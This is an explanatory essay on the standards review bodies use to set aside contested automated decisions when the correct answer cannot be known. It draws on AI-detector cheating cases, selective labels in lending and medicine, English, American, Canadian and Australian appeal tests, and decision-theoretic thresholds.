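# Standards for overturning contested automated decisions when the correct answer cannot be known

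## Why is there sometimes no correct answer to check a decision against?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that a human makes in heavy reliance on a system's output. Lenders, universities, hospitals and benefit offices all make them. People can often challenge an unfavourable decision before a review body, such as an internal reviewer, ombudsman, tribunal or court. Review is fairly simple where ground truth exists, meaning an independent record of the correct answer, because the reviewer can look it up. In many disputes no such record exists, and the reviewer must still uphold the decision or set it aside. There are two competing tests for setting it aside, which are whether the decision is too unsafe to stand and whether the challenger has proved it wrong. Which test makes sense depends partly on why the answer is missing.

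A dispute at Adelphi University in New York shows the difficulty. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, handed in an essay for a world civilization course after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a score of 100% from Turnitin, a service that estimates whether software wrote a text. Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both gave a 0% chance of AI authorship. The university still found him responsible, sent him to a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

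A judge of the state's Supreme Court (a trial court, despite the name) annulled the finding. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) held that it was "without valid basis and devoid of reason", mainly because a later email from Oelze had undercut his own accusation. The university had also ignored the two favourable detector results, and the official who issued the finding had handled the appeal against it. Marber did not decide who wrote the essay. CBS News reported in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* that the court had found Newby did not use AI, but the judgment contains no such finding.

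It is hard to see how anyone could establish for certain who wrote an essay from the finished text alone, since the words would be the same whoever wrote them. Detectors estimate authorship from those words and make errors in both directions, so another score would only add another estimate. Drafts, notes and a file's version history can make one answer much more likely, though a determined cheat could fake those too.

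Some texts contain details that can be checked. Ali, in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*, reports that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references. Anyone can look up whether a reference exists, but the authorship of the thesis is still an inference, because people also invent citations.

### Past facts that nobody can now observe

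The question about Newby's essay has an answer, and Newby presumably knows it, but he is an interested party and there was no neutral witness. Accusations of theft often present the same problem. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe the hundreds of British postmasters whom courts convicted of theft or fraud over some twenty years based on evidence from flawed software. Whether each of them took money is a matter of fact, but the accounts that might have settled it came from the same program that had raised the suspicion.

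A review can change a decision without anyone learning which answer was correct. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, describes an example in *AI and academic misconduct*. A university panel decided that an autistic student had put large sections of AI-generated text into an essay. The student pointed out that the same detector had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted was written without AI. The OIA upheld the complaint because, among other failings, the panel had not properly considered the student's planning and preparation. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct, though nobody involved in either decision had seen the essay being written.

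In the Adelphi dispute, Oelze reported that Newby had denied using AI to fabricate the essay but had said that he used Grammarly, a writing assistant with generative features. A perfect recording of the student at his desk would show how he used the program, but whether that use amounts to having AI write the essay depends on how one reads the rules.

### Outcomes that the decision itself prevents

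Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model predicts that the applicant will default. Nobody will find out whether she would have repaid the loan, because it was never made.

Some decisions determine whether the outcome needed to check them is ever recorded. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a label being the recorded outcome of a case in machine learning. The term comes from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A judge can learn whether a released defendant reoffends, but not whether a detained defendant would have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that no data can recover the missing outcomes without further assumptions. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.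 If only some patients go on to the definitive test, estimates of the preliminary test's accuracy can be wrong.

Sometimes a decision prevents the outcome that would show whether it was correct. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether an AI system could do the work of its loan officers. Where the system would have refused a loan that the officers had made, he could check its decision against the repayment record. Where the system would have lent and the officers had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record. A lender can therefore count its bad loans but not the good borrowers it turned away, and most complaints come from people it turned away.

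Statistics can recover something for the population as a whole. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that brackets the unknown: assume first that all the applicants whom the officers refused and the system would have approved go on to default, then that they all repay, and the truth must lie somewhere between. In the simplest version, with one set of officers, the width of that range is

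(1 + ℓ) × Pr(officers refuse, system approves),

where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower, taking the cost of one bad loan as 1. Say the two costs are equal and this kind of disagreement affects 10% of applicants. The range is then 0.2 wide, which means that the best and worst cases for the system lie twenty bad loans apart per hundred applicants. Data from a second set of officers can narrow the range. It does nothing for the individual with a complaint, whose own answer is as blank as before.

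Retraining the model on new results does not necessarily help either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model accepts only one type of person and observes only successes among them. The data never include the people whose results might have corrected the model, so it ends up at the most extreme setting available.

The hardest example comes from intensive care. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 patients whom doctors had resuscitated after cardiac arrest at one American centre. For 1,650 of them, the patient's representatives and doctors withdrew life support, usually because the doctors saw no prospect of recovery. Those patients died, and no one can know whether any of them would have woken. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes in ten defensible ways and trained models on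 each version. The models performed about equally well on patients whose outcome was known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one method predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%. The team also consulted a panel of 38 experts, but a panel can only offer opinions about an event that did not happen. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which takes up the same medical problem, treats such opinions as "imperfect but clinically meaningful expert guesses".

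There may be no true answer to whether a refused borrower would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for two readings. The repayment label may exist for everyone but stay hidden for those refused, in which case a refusal can be a mistake that nobody will ever discover. Or the label may come into being only on acceptance, in which case there is no fact for a refusal to contradict, and a reviewer who demands proof that the applicant "would have repaid" is asking for something that does not exist. Schoeffer and colleagues lean towards the second view when they describe this indeterminacy as a property of the world that more information could not remove.

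### Judgements with no separate fact behind them

An essay has no correct grade beyond what competent graders would give it, and competent graders disagree. Software that marks essays learns to reproduce the marks that teachers gave to earlier ones. Barocas and colleagues write that where objective ground truth is unavailable, "there is no way to escape human judgment", and they warn that the software can make such judgement look like measurement. A program that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may match human marks quite well, because better writers tend to use more of it, even if the program does not assess whether the essay is coherent or true.

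Averaging several graders' marks for an essay makes the score more stable. It also makes the score more accurate if the graders differ because of error, such as when one was tired. But if they differ because one values originality and another values structure, the average is a compromise between two ideas of a good essay, and neither grader need accept it as the right mark.

Decisions about how much care a disabled person needs also have no correct answer to check against, because "need" depends on what kind of life public money should support. They can still be criticized. Barocas and colleagues describe a system for deciding who was eligible for a state-provided caregiver, in which an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. Something clearly went wrong in that assessment, even though no record exists of the correct amount of care for that person.

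### Substitutes that pass for the truth

Organisations often cannot measure what matters, so they measure something related to it. Police forces use arrests as a measure of crime, although many crimes lead to no arrest and officers choose whom to arrest. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the further example of predicting a student's grade from their school's past results.

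In a well-known case, Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a system for choosing patients for extra medical support underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. Its developers had trained it to predict health costs, apparently as a stand-in for health needs, but Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because of disparities in who seeks and receives care. If one of these Black patients challenged her low score, a reviewer might find that the prediction closely matched her later medical bills and call the system accurate, even though the match would show only that it had predicted her costs correctly.

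Such a substitute is more misleading than a missing value, because a reviewer can check the decision against it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a consensus document, recommends that those who document medical data flag these substitutes as labels at high risk of bias. With that flag, a reviewer knows to be wary of the cost figure but still has no measure of need. Barocas and colleagues also raise the possibility that saving money was the real aim. If so, the patient's objection would be to the goal, and a better measure of need would not resolve it.

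### Two senses of "correct"

So far "correct" has covered two different things, and much confusion about contested decisions comes from sliding between them. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give definitions that keep them apart. Let *y* be the fact that the decision-maker cares about, with the value 1 or 0. A decision *d* is correct in outcome if it matches that fact:

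*d* = *y*.

Let *x* be the person's true data, *p*(*x*) the true probability that *y* = 1 given those data, and τ the cut-off that the decision-maker has chosen. A decision is correct on the evidence if

*d* = 1 when *p*(*x*) > τ, and *d* = 0 otherwise.

(Freiesleben and colleagues use the terms "normatively correct" and "epistemically correct".)

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 20%. Here *y* = 1 means that the applicant would default, *d* = 1 means refusal, and τ = 0.20. If an applicant's true risk is 25%, refusal is correct on the evidence, even though she has a 75% chance of repaying. If a hundred people like her apply, the lender is right on the evidence to refuse them all, but about seventy-five of those refusals are wrong in outcome because the applicants would have repaid. The policy can be reasonable if the lender loses four times as much on a default as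 it earns on a repaid loan, because at a 20% risk the expected loss (0.2 × 4) equals the expected gain (0.8 × 1).

A decision can also be wrong on the evidence but right in outcome. Suppose the lender's file contains a court judgment against a different person with the same name, and the applicant's true risk is 10%. Refusing her is wrong on the evidence, even if she would have lost her job the next year and defaulted. "A good outcome is not the same as a good decision" (*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, 2026), since outcomes depend partly on luck. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant with everything against him who would later win the lottery and repay in full. Refusing him is wrong in outcome, though no reviewer could have known it.

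The second sense only partly solves the reviewer's problem, because the true probability *p*(*x*) can't be observed any more than *y* can. The lender has only a model's estimate of it, calculated from whatever data the lender holds. A reviewer can at least check that data and assess how good the estimate is. But the probability also depends on which facts *x* includes. If an insurer knows only that a driver owns a red sports car, it may quote her a high risk that is correct for owners of such cars, even though she is an excellent driver. Adding her driving record to *x* changes the correct probability.

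The definitions also fit some disputes better than others. When a student is accused of cheating, *y* is definite, and knowing that the accusation was reasonable given her data will not console her. For the refused borrower, *y* is either hidden or undefined. An essay grade has no independent *y*, so "correct in outcome" has no meaning for it.

### Burden and standard of proof

When a reviewer cannot look up the correct answer, two legal rules determine how the remaining doubt is resolved. One is the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. For example, if a university must prove that a student cheated and the evidence is evenly balanced, the student wins.

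The standard of proof is how certain the review body must be before it accepts a claim of fact. Under the common civil standard, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in the US, a preponderance of the evidence.

Adelphi's own code of conduct required a preponderance of the evidence. In its *Casework note* on AI complaints, the OIA likewise refers to the balance of probability, and it places the burden on the university, so the student does not have to disprove the charge. Universities do not always follow this. In another OIA case summary, *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a university gave an international student a zero after an oral examination, partly because the student had not shown that the work was their own. The OIA upheld that complaint too. Huang and Grote, writing about challenges to algorithmic decisions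 in general, describe a different arrangement, in which developers and institutions must show that the model as a whole is reliable, but the person affected must detect the error in her own case. The lack of a known correct answer then counts against the challenger rather than against the institution, as it would under the OIA's approach.

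## What does each test ask of a review body?

Suppose a university relies on a high detector score to find that a student used AI to write her essay. She appeals with an early draft and a low score from another detector. The reviewer reads everything and still cannot tell whether she cheated. Under the proof-of-error test, the finding stands because she has not shown that it was wrong. Under the unsafety test, the reviewer would probably set it aside because the university might well have cleared her if it had seen the draft. A third option is a fresh decision, in which the reviewer decides the case again without first asking whether the original was faulty. The result then depends on which side carries the burden of proof.

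Courts and tribunals developed all three approaches for decisions made by people. The unsafety test comes from criminal appeals in England and Wales, the best-known proof-of-error tests come from civil appeals in North America, and Australia has a system of tribunals based on making fresh decisions.

### When a conviction is unsafe

Section 2 of the Criminal Appeal Act 1968 governs appeals against conviction by people tried in the Crown Court, where juries sit. As amended in 1995, it requires the Court of Appeal to allow an appeal "if they think that the conviction is unsafe" and to dismiss it otherwise. The Act does not define "unsafe".

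The earlier version had separate grounds for unsafe or unsatisfactory verdicts, errors of law and irregularities at the trial. It also let the court dismiss a well-founded appeal if no miscarriage of justice had actually occurred. In 1993 a Royal Commission recommended that Parliament replace all this with one ground, that the conviction "is or may be unsafe". Parliament left out "or may be", which ministers thought unnecessary.

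The best-known account of what the judges should ask themselves comes from *R v Cooper* (1969), which predates the current wording. The defendant said the witness had identified the wrong man. The jury had heard all the evidence and the trial judge had directed it properly, so he could not point to a mistake in the trial. Lord Justice Widgery said the court must in the end ask itself "a subjective question", whether the judges were content to let the matter stand or had "some lurking doubt" that made them wonder whether an injustice had been done. The court quashed the conviction.

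Later judges have been wary of this. In *R v Bamber* (2002) the court said its function was not to decide whether the jury had been right. In *R v Pope* (2012) the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Judge, said that a lurking doubt alone would justify quashing a conviction only in the most exceptional circumstances, and that judges must reach such a doubt by reasoned analysis of the evidence or the trial. APPEAL, a charity that represents people who say they were wrongly convicted, considers that the ground has "all but fallen into extinction", according to The Justice Gap's *‘Not just improper but unconstitutional’*, a 2025 magazine report. Judges resist using this ground largely because the jury heard the witnesses and they did not. That reason is weak when a lender's software has scored an application form, because the reviewer can read the same form.

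Most successful challenges to the facts depend on new evidence. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes the rules in its 2025 consultation summary, *Criminal Appeals*. An appeal court may admit fresh evidence if it thinks this "necessary or expedient in the interests of justice". It must consider whether the evidence is believable, whether it might support the appeal, whether the trial court could have admitted it, and whether there is a reasonable explanation for not presenting it at trial. The Law Commission worries that judges sometimes treat these four considerations as conditions that the appellant must satisfy.

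*R v Pendleton* (2001) is the leading case on how appeal judges should assess new evidence they have admitted. A jury convicted Donald Pendleton in 1986 of a 1971 murder. Many years later, a psychologist testified that he had been vulnerable when the police questioned him, which cast doubt on what he had said. The Court of Appeal heard this evidence but upheld the conviction. The House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed it. Lord Bingham explained that appeal judges are badly placed to weigh new evidence alongside everything the jury heard, so in a difficult case they should test their own view by asking whether the evidence "might reasonably have affected the decision of the trial jury to convict". If so, the conviction is unsafe. The Privy Council added in *Dial v Trinidad and Tobago* (2005) that the judges must still decide for themselves, and that imagining the jury's reaction is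 a way to check their judgement.

A reviewer of a fully automated decision can often rerun the system without the error instead of imagining what it would have decided. If the lender's file contains somebody else's debt, the reviewer can delete the debt and run the model again. This will show whether the error affected the decision, though a second refusal doesn't prove that the applicant would have defaulted. Rerunning the system also works only for information that it can take as input. A detector that scores finished text can't use the student's early draft as evidence, so someone has to judge what difference the draft should make.

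### Unsafe without being innocent

A person can win an appeal against conviction without proving innocence. The Law Commission explains that the court will allow an appeal if the person is, or possibly is, innocent. The court will also almost always allow an appeal if the trial as a whole was unfair, or if the prosecution involved an abuse of process serious enough to be an "affront to justice". The Law Commission provisionally proposes legislation to confirm this, because some have suggested that strong evidence of guilt can make up for an unfair trial.

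In October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five City traders accused of conspiring to rig benchmark interest rates. The chair of the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which had referred their cases to the court, attributed the result to legal errors and misdirection of the jury. The ruling followed the Supreme Court's 2025 decision to quash the conviction of another trader, Tom Hayes, because his jury had not been properly directed. The judges in that case said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him.

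A court can overturn a decision even when the facts are undisputed. The CCRC describes a teenager who pleaded guilty to producing cannabis. Officials later found reasonable grounds to believe he was a victim of trafficking. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because it found that prosecutors would probably not have brought the case if they had known his real age.

It would be odd to uphold these convictions on the ground that the defendants may have been guilty. The state's authority to punish them came from a fair trial and a properly reached verdict, and the appeal judges had no verdict of their own to replace it. They can order a retrial, partly because, according to the Law Commission, they decide whether a conviction is safe without deciding guilt. This also means that a person whose conviction they quash may still be refused compensation, because the law requires proof of innocence.

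The judge in Orion Newby's case against Adelphi University annulled the finding without deciding who wrote the essay. This approach was similar to the English test, although the case was not criminal and the judge did not apply that test.

### When the challenger must show a mistake

In American federal courts, an appeal court may set aside a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are "clearly erroneous". The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948) that a finding can meet this test even when some evidence supports it, provided the appeal judges are left with a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. A federal appeals court in Chicago said in 1988 that a probable mistake is not enough.

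*Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) shows how much the clear-error test protects the first decision. Phyllis Anderson had applied to run a city's recreation programme, and the trial judge found that the city had turned her down because she was a woman. An appeal court weighed the evidence differently and reversed the finding. The Supreme Court restored it, holding that if the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's choice between them "cannot be clearly erroneous".

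This rule is severe on challengers when the correct answer cannot be known. If nobody can establish who wrote an essay, the evidence will often permit two views, and a challenger who can only show that her view is just as good will lose, even if the reviewer thinks she is probably innocent. The rule protects whoever won the first time. That was Anderson in her own case, but in disputes over automated decisions it is usually the institution.

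Canada's Supreme Court uses the phrase "palpable and overriding error", which it explained at length in *Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002). A palpable error is plain to see, and an overriding error undermines the result. A refused loan applicant who shows that the lender has her old address on file has not shown an overriding error if the address made no difference to her score. If the file contains another person's debt, and the model accepts her once someone removes it, she has shown both parts. The proof-of-error test can therefore work quite well for mistakes in the data, but it is much less useful to someone who says that the model produced a bad result from accurate data.

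English courts apply a similar test to criminal sentences, which, like essay grades, have no single correct value. The Court of Appeal, which also decides whether convictions are unsafe, will reduce a sentence only if it is "not justified by law", "manifestly excessive" or "wrong in principle". When prosecutors complain that a sentence is too short, the judges ask whether it falls outside the range that a judge could reasonably have considered appropriate. An error is then a sentence outside the acceptable range, so the judges don't have to identify the one right answer. A university reviewing a grade could likewise ask whether any competent marker could have given the essay that mark.

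### Deciding the case again

Australian tribunals carry out merits review, which means they make the contested decision again with the powers of the original official. A person refused a visa or a pension can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an earlier tribunal in 2024. In the classic statement of the test, from the deportation case *Drake v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs* (1979), the tribunal must ask whether the decision was "the correct or preferable one on the material before the Tribunal". It does not matter whether the official acted sensibly on what was known at the time.

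If the law allows only one answer on the facts, the tribunal must give that "correct" answer. If the official had a discretion, several answers may be lawful, and the tribunal chooses the "preferable" one, meaning the one it thinks best. This suits judgements that cannot be checked against a separate fact, such as how much care a disabled person needs. A challenger can ask for a better assessment without showing that the first was wrong.

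The approach helps less when nobody can recover the facts. A tribunal deciding whether a student cheated has the same incomplete evidence the university had, plus anything found since. In *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), the Federal Court of Australia held that neither side automatically carries a formal burden of proof before the tribunal. If the evidence does not settle the question, the result depends on what the relevant statute requires the decision-maker to be satisfied of.

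England uses fresh decisions too, in its lower criminal courts. A person who pleaded not guilty and was convicted by magistrates can have the whole case heard again in the Crown Court, without needing permission if the appeal is in time. According to the Law Commission's figures, magistrates' courts convicted 1,096,074 people in the year to June 2024, about twenty times as many as the Crown Court. Their hearings are quicker and cheaper than jury trials, from which the right of appeal is narrower. Most automated decisions are much more like the magistrates' hearing. The drawback of fresh decisions is cost, because a lender or benefits office that uses software to avoid employing assessors would have to employ some for the reviews.

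### Getting a review and winning it

Huang and Grote distinguish the triggering standard, which a challenger meets by showing enough to have a decision reviewed, from the overturn standard, which requires showing enough to have it set aside. They base their account of contestability on the triggering standard, the lower of the two, which they describe as a "serious possibility of error". The information a challenger uses to meet it need not explain the decision. For example, an applicant could support her case by showing that the model was very uncertain about her, even though this wouldn't explain her score.

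Criminal appeals in England and Wales have two standards for starting a review. A first appeal needs permission from a judge, who asks whether it is "arguable". Someone who has already lost an appeal must usually go to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which can send a conviction back to the court if there is a "real possibility" that the judges would not uphold it. In a 1999 case about the CCRC, Lord Bingham said that a real possibility is more than an outside chance but can be less than a probability. The CCRC also needs new evidence or a new argument, except in "exceptional circumstances".

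The CCRC's October 2026 press release, *Man's murder conviction referred*, describes a case that shows how the two standards differ. Nicholas Curtis argued self-defence at his murder trial. The CCRC found no record of whether the judge had considered another defence, loss of control, which would have reduced the crime to manslaughter. It referred the conviction to the Court of Appeal because there was a real possibility that the jury should have had the chance to consider that defence. The CCRC did not have to decide whether the jury would have accepted it, and the court may still find the conviction safe.

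The CCRC received 1,841 applications in 2025/26 and referred only 45 cases, about one for every 41 applications (*Record number of applications to the Criminal Cases Review Commission*, 2026). That was still 45% more referrals than in the previous year.

Critics object that the "real possibility" test makes the CCRC predict what another body will do. The Justice Gap reports that a parliamentary inquiry, the Westminster Commission on Miscarriages of Justice, found that this had made the CCRC "too deferential to the Court of Appeal". Penney Lewis, the Law Commissioner for criminal law, said that the test could also lead it to investigate too narrowly. Critics usually cite the case of Andrew Malkinson, who spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. In 2007, forensic testing found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing. The CCRC rejected his applications in 2012 and 2020 and referred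 the case only after a third, and the court quashed his convictions in 2023. But the wording of the "real possibility" test may not have been to blame. An independent review criticized the CCRC for repeatedly failing to see why the DNA mattered, a mistake the CCRC could also have made under a more generous test.

The requirement for something new can also make the cases that looked weakest at trial the hardest to refer, which researchers at Exeter University call "bizarre and troubling" in The Justice Gap's *Miscarriages of justice watchdog struggling to refer weakest convictions back to courts*. One man's conviction rested on a witness who had failed to pick him out at a first identity parade, picked him out at another months later, and had originally described someone of a different race. The jury knew all this, so there was nothing new to find. A student found guilty of cheating solely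 because of a detector score would face the same difficulty if her university accepted appeals only on new evidence, because the score was already weak evidence when the university made its decision.

The Law Commission's 2025 *Criminal appeals* project outline proposes replacing the "real possibility" test with one based on the CCRC's own view of the case. Lewis wants the CCRC to begin by asking whether the conviction might be unsafe, instead of guessing what the judges would do. The Court of Appeal would still apply the unsafety test, so the change would affect only who gets a hearing. The Justice Gap reports that of 35 organisations and individuals who responded on this point, only the Crown Prosecution Service defended the present test.

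Hannah Quirk, an academic who also wants to scrap the test, thought the change would make no difference in 95% of cases. The CCRC pointed out that 25,000 former applicants could legitimately ask it to review their cases again. According to The Justice Gap, Lewis told a lawyers' conference that she was not persuaded there would be many hopeless referrals, although she accepted that some people would reapply.

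The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), published in June, still gave 2026 as the expected date of the final report, but there was no sign of that report by early December. The CCRC was still using the "real possibility" test that autumn.

An institution that handles complaints in stages can easily create the same problem for itself. If front-line staff pass on only the complaints they expect the appeals panel to uphold, the panel's overturn standard becomes the triggering standard too, and the panel never sees the cases that might have changed its mind.

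### Does "unsafe" make sense outside criminal law?

A criminal jury must be sure of guilt before it convicts, so a reasonable doubt that survives the appeal is a reason to quash the conviction. Most automated decisions never had to meet such a high standard. A university may need to find only that cheating was more likely than not. The lender in the earlier example refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%, even though an applicant with a true risk of 25% would probably have repaid. If doubt about the outcome were enough to make a decision unsafe, every such refusal would be unsafe, and the lender would have to approve nearly everyone.

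The test can meet this objection if the reviewer judges safety by the standard that applied to the original decision. Lord Bingham's question in *Pendleton* was about a jury that had to be sure. For the loan, the equivalent question is whether the new information might reasonably have led the lender to approve it under its own 20% cut-off. Suppose a correction to the applicant's file puts her risk of default anywhere from 15% to 30%. The refusal is unsafe, because her risk may well have been below the cut-off. If the evidence puts her risk between 23% and 27%, the refusal is safe even though she would probably have repaid. The reviewer looks for serious doubt about whether the decision was correct on the evidence, and does not try to settle whether she would in fact have repaid.

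This answer has drawbacks. A low original standard gives the challenger less protection, and the reviewer accepts the lender's cut-off, however harsh it is. An error of just a few points near the cut-off can also change the result.

The moral argument behind the criminal test is harder to apply outside criminal law. As the Law Commission notes, much of criminal procedure rests on the idea that punishing an innocent person is worse than letting guilty people go free. Few people believe that a bank should make any number of bad loans to avoid refusing one good borrower. Whether doubt should favour the challenger outside criminal law depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Objections to an unfair process carry over more easily. If a university finds that a student cheated, for example, it is unfair for the official who made that decision to hear the appeal, whether the university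 had to be sure of the cheating or only had to think it probable.

The proof-of-error test has a similar weakness. In *Housen*, the Supreme Court of Canada gave several reasons for deferring to trial judges, including their familiarity with all the evidence, their advantage in hearing witnesses, and the cost of trying everything twice. An applicant refused by a model has usually had no hearing. Only the cost clearly applies to her case, and cost alone is a fairly weak reason to make her prove that the refusal was wrong.

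### Vagueness and finality

A test that depends on whether judges "think" a conviction is unsafe gives little guidance to anyone preparing an appeal, and two panels could easily disagree about the same case. A review body handling thousands of complaints about one algorithm would need its reviewers to be more consistent.

But the usual alternatives are not much more precise. A "definite and firm conviction" is also a state of mind, and the dead fish comparison does not make it more precise. The *Pendleton* question gives reviewers something more definite to consider, and *Pope* requires them to give reasons that others can examine. The Law Commission provisionally favours keeping the word "unsafe" and adding a statutory statement that it covers unfair trials and abuses of process. An organisation reviewing automated decisions could similarly keep "unsafe" as its test and list defects that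 normally make a decision unsafe, such as data about the wrong person, while leaving room for defects that nobody has thought of.

The other complaint is that doubt is easy to raise, so decisions would never be final. Finality matters to people besides the institution. A victim may have to go through a second trial, and a student who received the last place on a course could lose it if the university reopens someone else's rejection. The Law Commission includes finality among its principles for criminal appeals but considers it more important that no innocent person remains convicted. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wants the principles to go further and ensure that finality never outweighs fairness.

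In practice the English system protects finality mostly by restricting who gets a review. People have 28 days to seek permission to appeal, and after one appeal they usually need a referral from the CCRC to get another. These restrictions can become too strict. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled in *R v Jogee* that courts had been applying the wrong law to people who joined in a crime during which someone else committed a worse one. People convicted under the old law who had missed the deadline had to show "substantial injustice" as well as the legal error. By the time of the Law Commission's consultation, only two such appeals had succeeded. Courts had feared an unmanageable number of appeals, and an agency that discovers a fault in its software will have the same worry, since the fault may affect every decision the software has made. Unlike the courts, though, the agency can often rerun the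 old cases itself and find out whose result changes, without waiting for each person to appeal.

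## How does each test distribute mistakes, and when is each justified?

A review body that cannot find out the right answer will sometimes leave a wrong decision in place and sometimes set aside a right one. If it overturns decisions more readily, it will leave fewer wrong decisions in place but set aside more right ones. The choice between the two tests therefore depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it does.

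### The point at which reversal does less harm

Let *q* be the probability that the decision under review is wrong. Let *K* be the cost of keeping a wrong decision and *R* the cost of reversing a right one, where "cost" covers every kind of harm, including harm to people outside the case. If the reviewer upholds the decision, the expected cost is *q* × *K*. If she sets it aside, the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *R*. Reversal does less harm on average when

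*qK* > (1 − *q*)*R*,

which rearranges to

*q* > *R* / (*R* + *K*).

If keeping a wrong decision is nine times as bad as reversing a right one, the reviewer should reverse any decision whose chance of being wrong is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. That includes a decision that is 85% likely to be right. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90% if reversing a right decision is nine times as bad as keeping a wrong one.

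The American law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give his rule as convicting when *P* > 1/(1 + *D*g/*D*i), where *P* is the probability of guilt, *D*g the harm of acquitting a guilty person and *D*i the harm of convicting an innocent one. Convicting under Kaplan's rule corresponds to upholding a decision under the formula above. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, shows that if this means convicting an innocent person is ten times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one, a court needs to be about 91% sure before it convicts. A reviewer with the same values would reverse a decision once the chance that it was wrong passed about 9%.

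The formula is a model of the two tests, not a rule of law. Courts do not calculate it, and English judges have never put a number on "unsafe". In the model, a low threshold works much like the unsafety test, and a threshold of 50% or more works like the proof-of-error test. If a probable mistake is not enough to meet the American "clearly erroneous" rule, that rule's threshold must be above 50%.

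### What counts as a wrong decision

A reviewer has to decide what "wrong" means before estimating *q*. The earlier loan applicant had a true default risk of 25%, and the lender's cut-off was 20%. If "wrong" means that the applicant would have repaid, *q* is 75%, and a reviewer who asks only whether the applicant would probably have repaid will reverse a refusal that followed the lender's own rule.

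That reviewer was wrong to treat the two mistakes as equally bad, because a default costs this lender four times what it earns on a repaid loan. With *R* = 4 and *K* = 1, the threshold is 80%, so a *q* of 75% is too low to overturn the refusal. The reviewer could instead take "wrong" to mean wrong on the evidence. Then *q* is the probability that the applicant's true risk of default is at or below 20%, and it is zero if the reviewer is sure that the risk is 25%.

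The lender's calculation leaves out the applicant's loss. Suppose she loses 2 from a wrongful refusal, on top of the lender's lost profit of 1. *K* is now 3, the threshold falls to 4/7 or 57%, and the reviewer should overturn the refusal. But this objection is to the cut-off itself and applies equally to every refused applicant with a risk below 43%. Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside and hold decision-makers to the level of risk they have chosen. That seems reasonable for a reviewer considering one complaint, though a regulator could fairly ask whether the cut-off is too harsh.

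### Ten thousand essays

An accusation of cheating is wrong if the student wrote the essay herself. Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays and AI wrote 5% of them. A detector catches 80% of those 500, or 400. Its false-alarm rate, the share of the 9,500 honest essays that it flags, is 1%, so it also flags 95 honest essays. Of its 495 flags, 95 are wrong, so *q* is about 19%, even though the detector clears 99% of honest students.

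| False-alarm rate | Honest essays flagged | AI essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Reversal does less harm if *K* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 19 | 400 | 4.5% | 21 × *R* |
| 1% | 95 | 400 | 19% | 4.2 × *R* |
| 4% | 380 | 400 | 49% | 1.05 × *R* |

Suppose the rate is 1% and the university has no evidence except the flags. If it upholds every finding, it punishes 95 honest students. If it reverses every finding, 400 cheats go unpunished. If a false finding is nine times as bad as a mistaken reversal, the harm from upholding is 95 × 9 = 855, compared with 400 from reversing, so the university should reverse. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the comparison is 95 against 400 and it should uphold.

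A real reviewer usually has something more to go on, such as an early draft. The standard way to include it is the likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, defines as how often one state of affairs produces the evidence compared with how often the other does. If honest students can show a convincing draft three times as often as cheats can, the ratio is 3. The odds that the flag is wrong were 95 to 400, and the draft makes them 285 to 400, which puts *q* at 42%. (This assumes that having a draft has no connection with the detector's score, once we know who wrote the essay.)

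### When the probability is itself uncertain

Measuring a false-alarm rate requires essays whose authorship is known. Even then, a rate measured on one group of students may not hold for another. If the reviewer knows only that the rate is between 0.2% and 4%, *q* could be anywhere from 4.5% to 49%.

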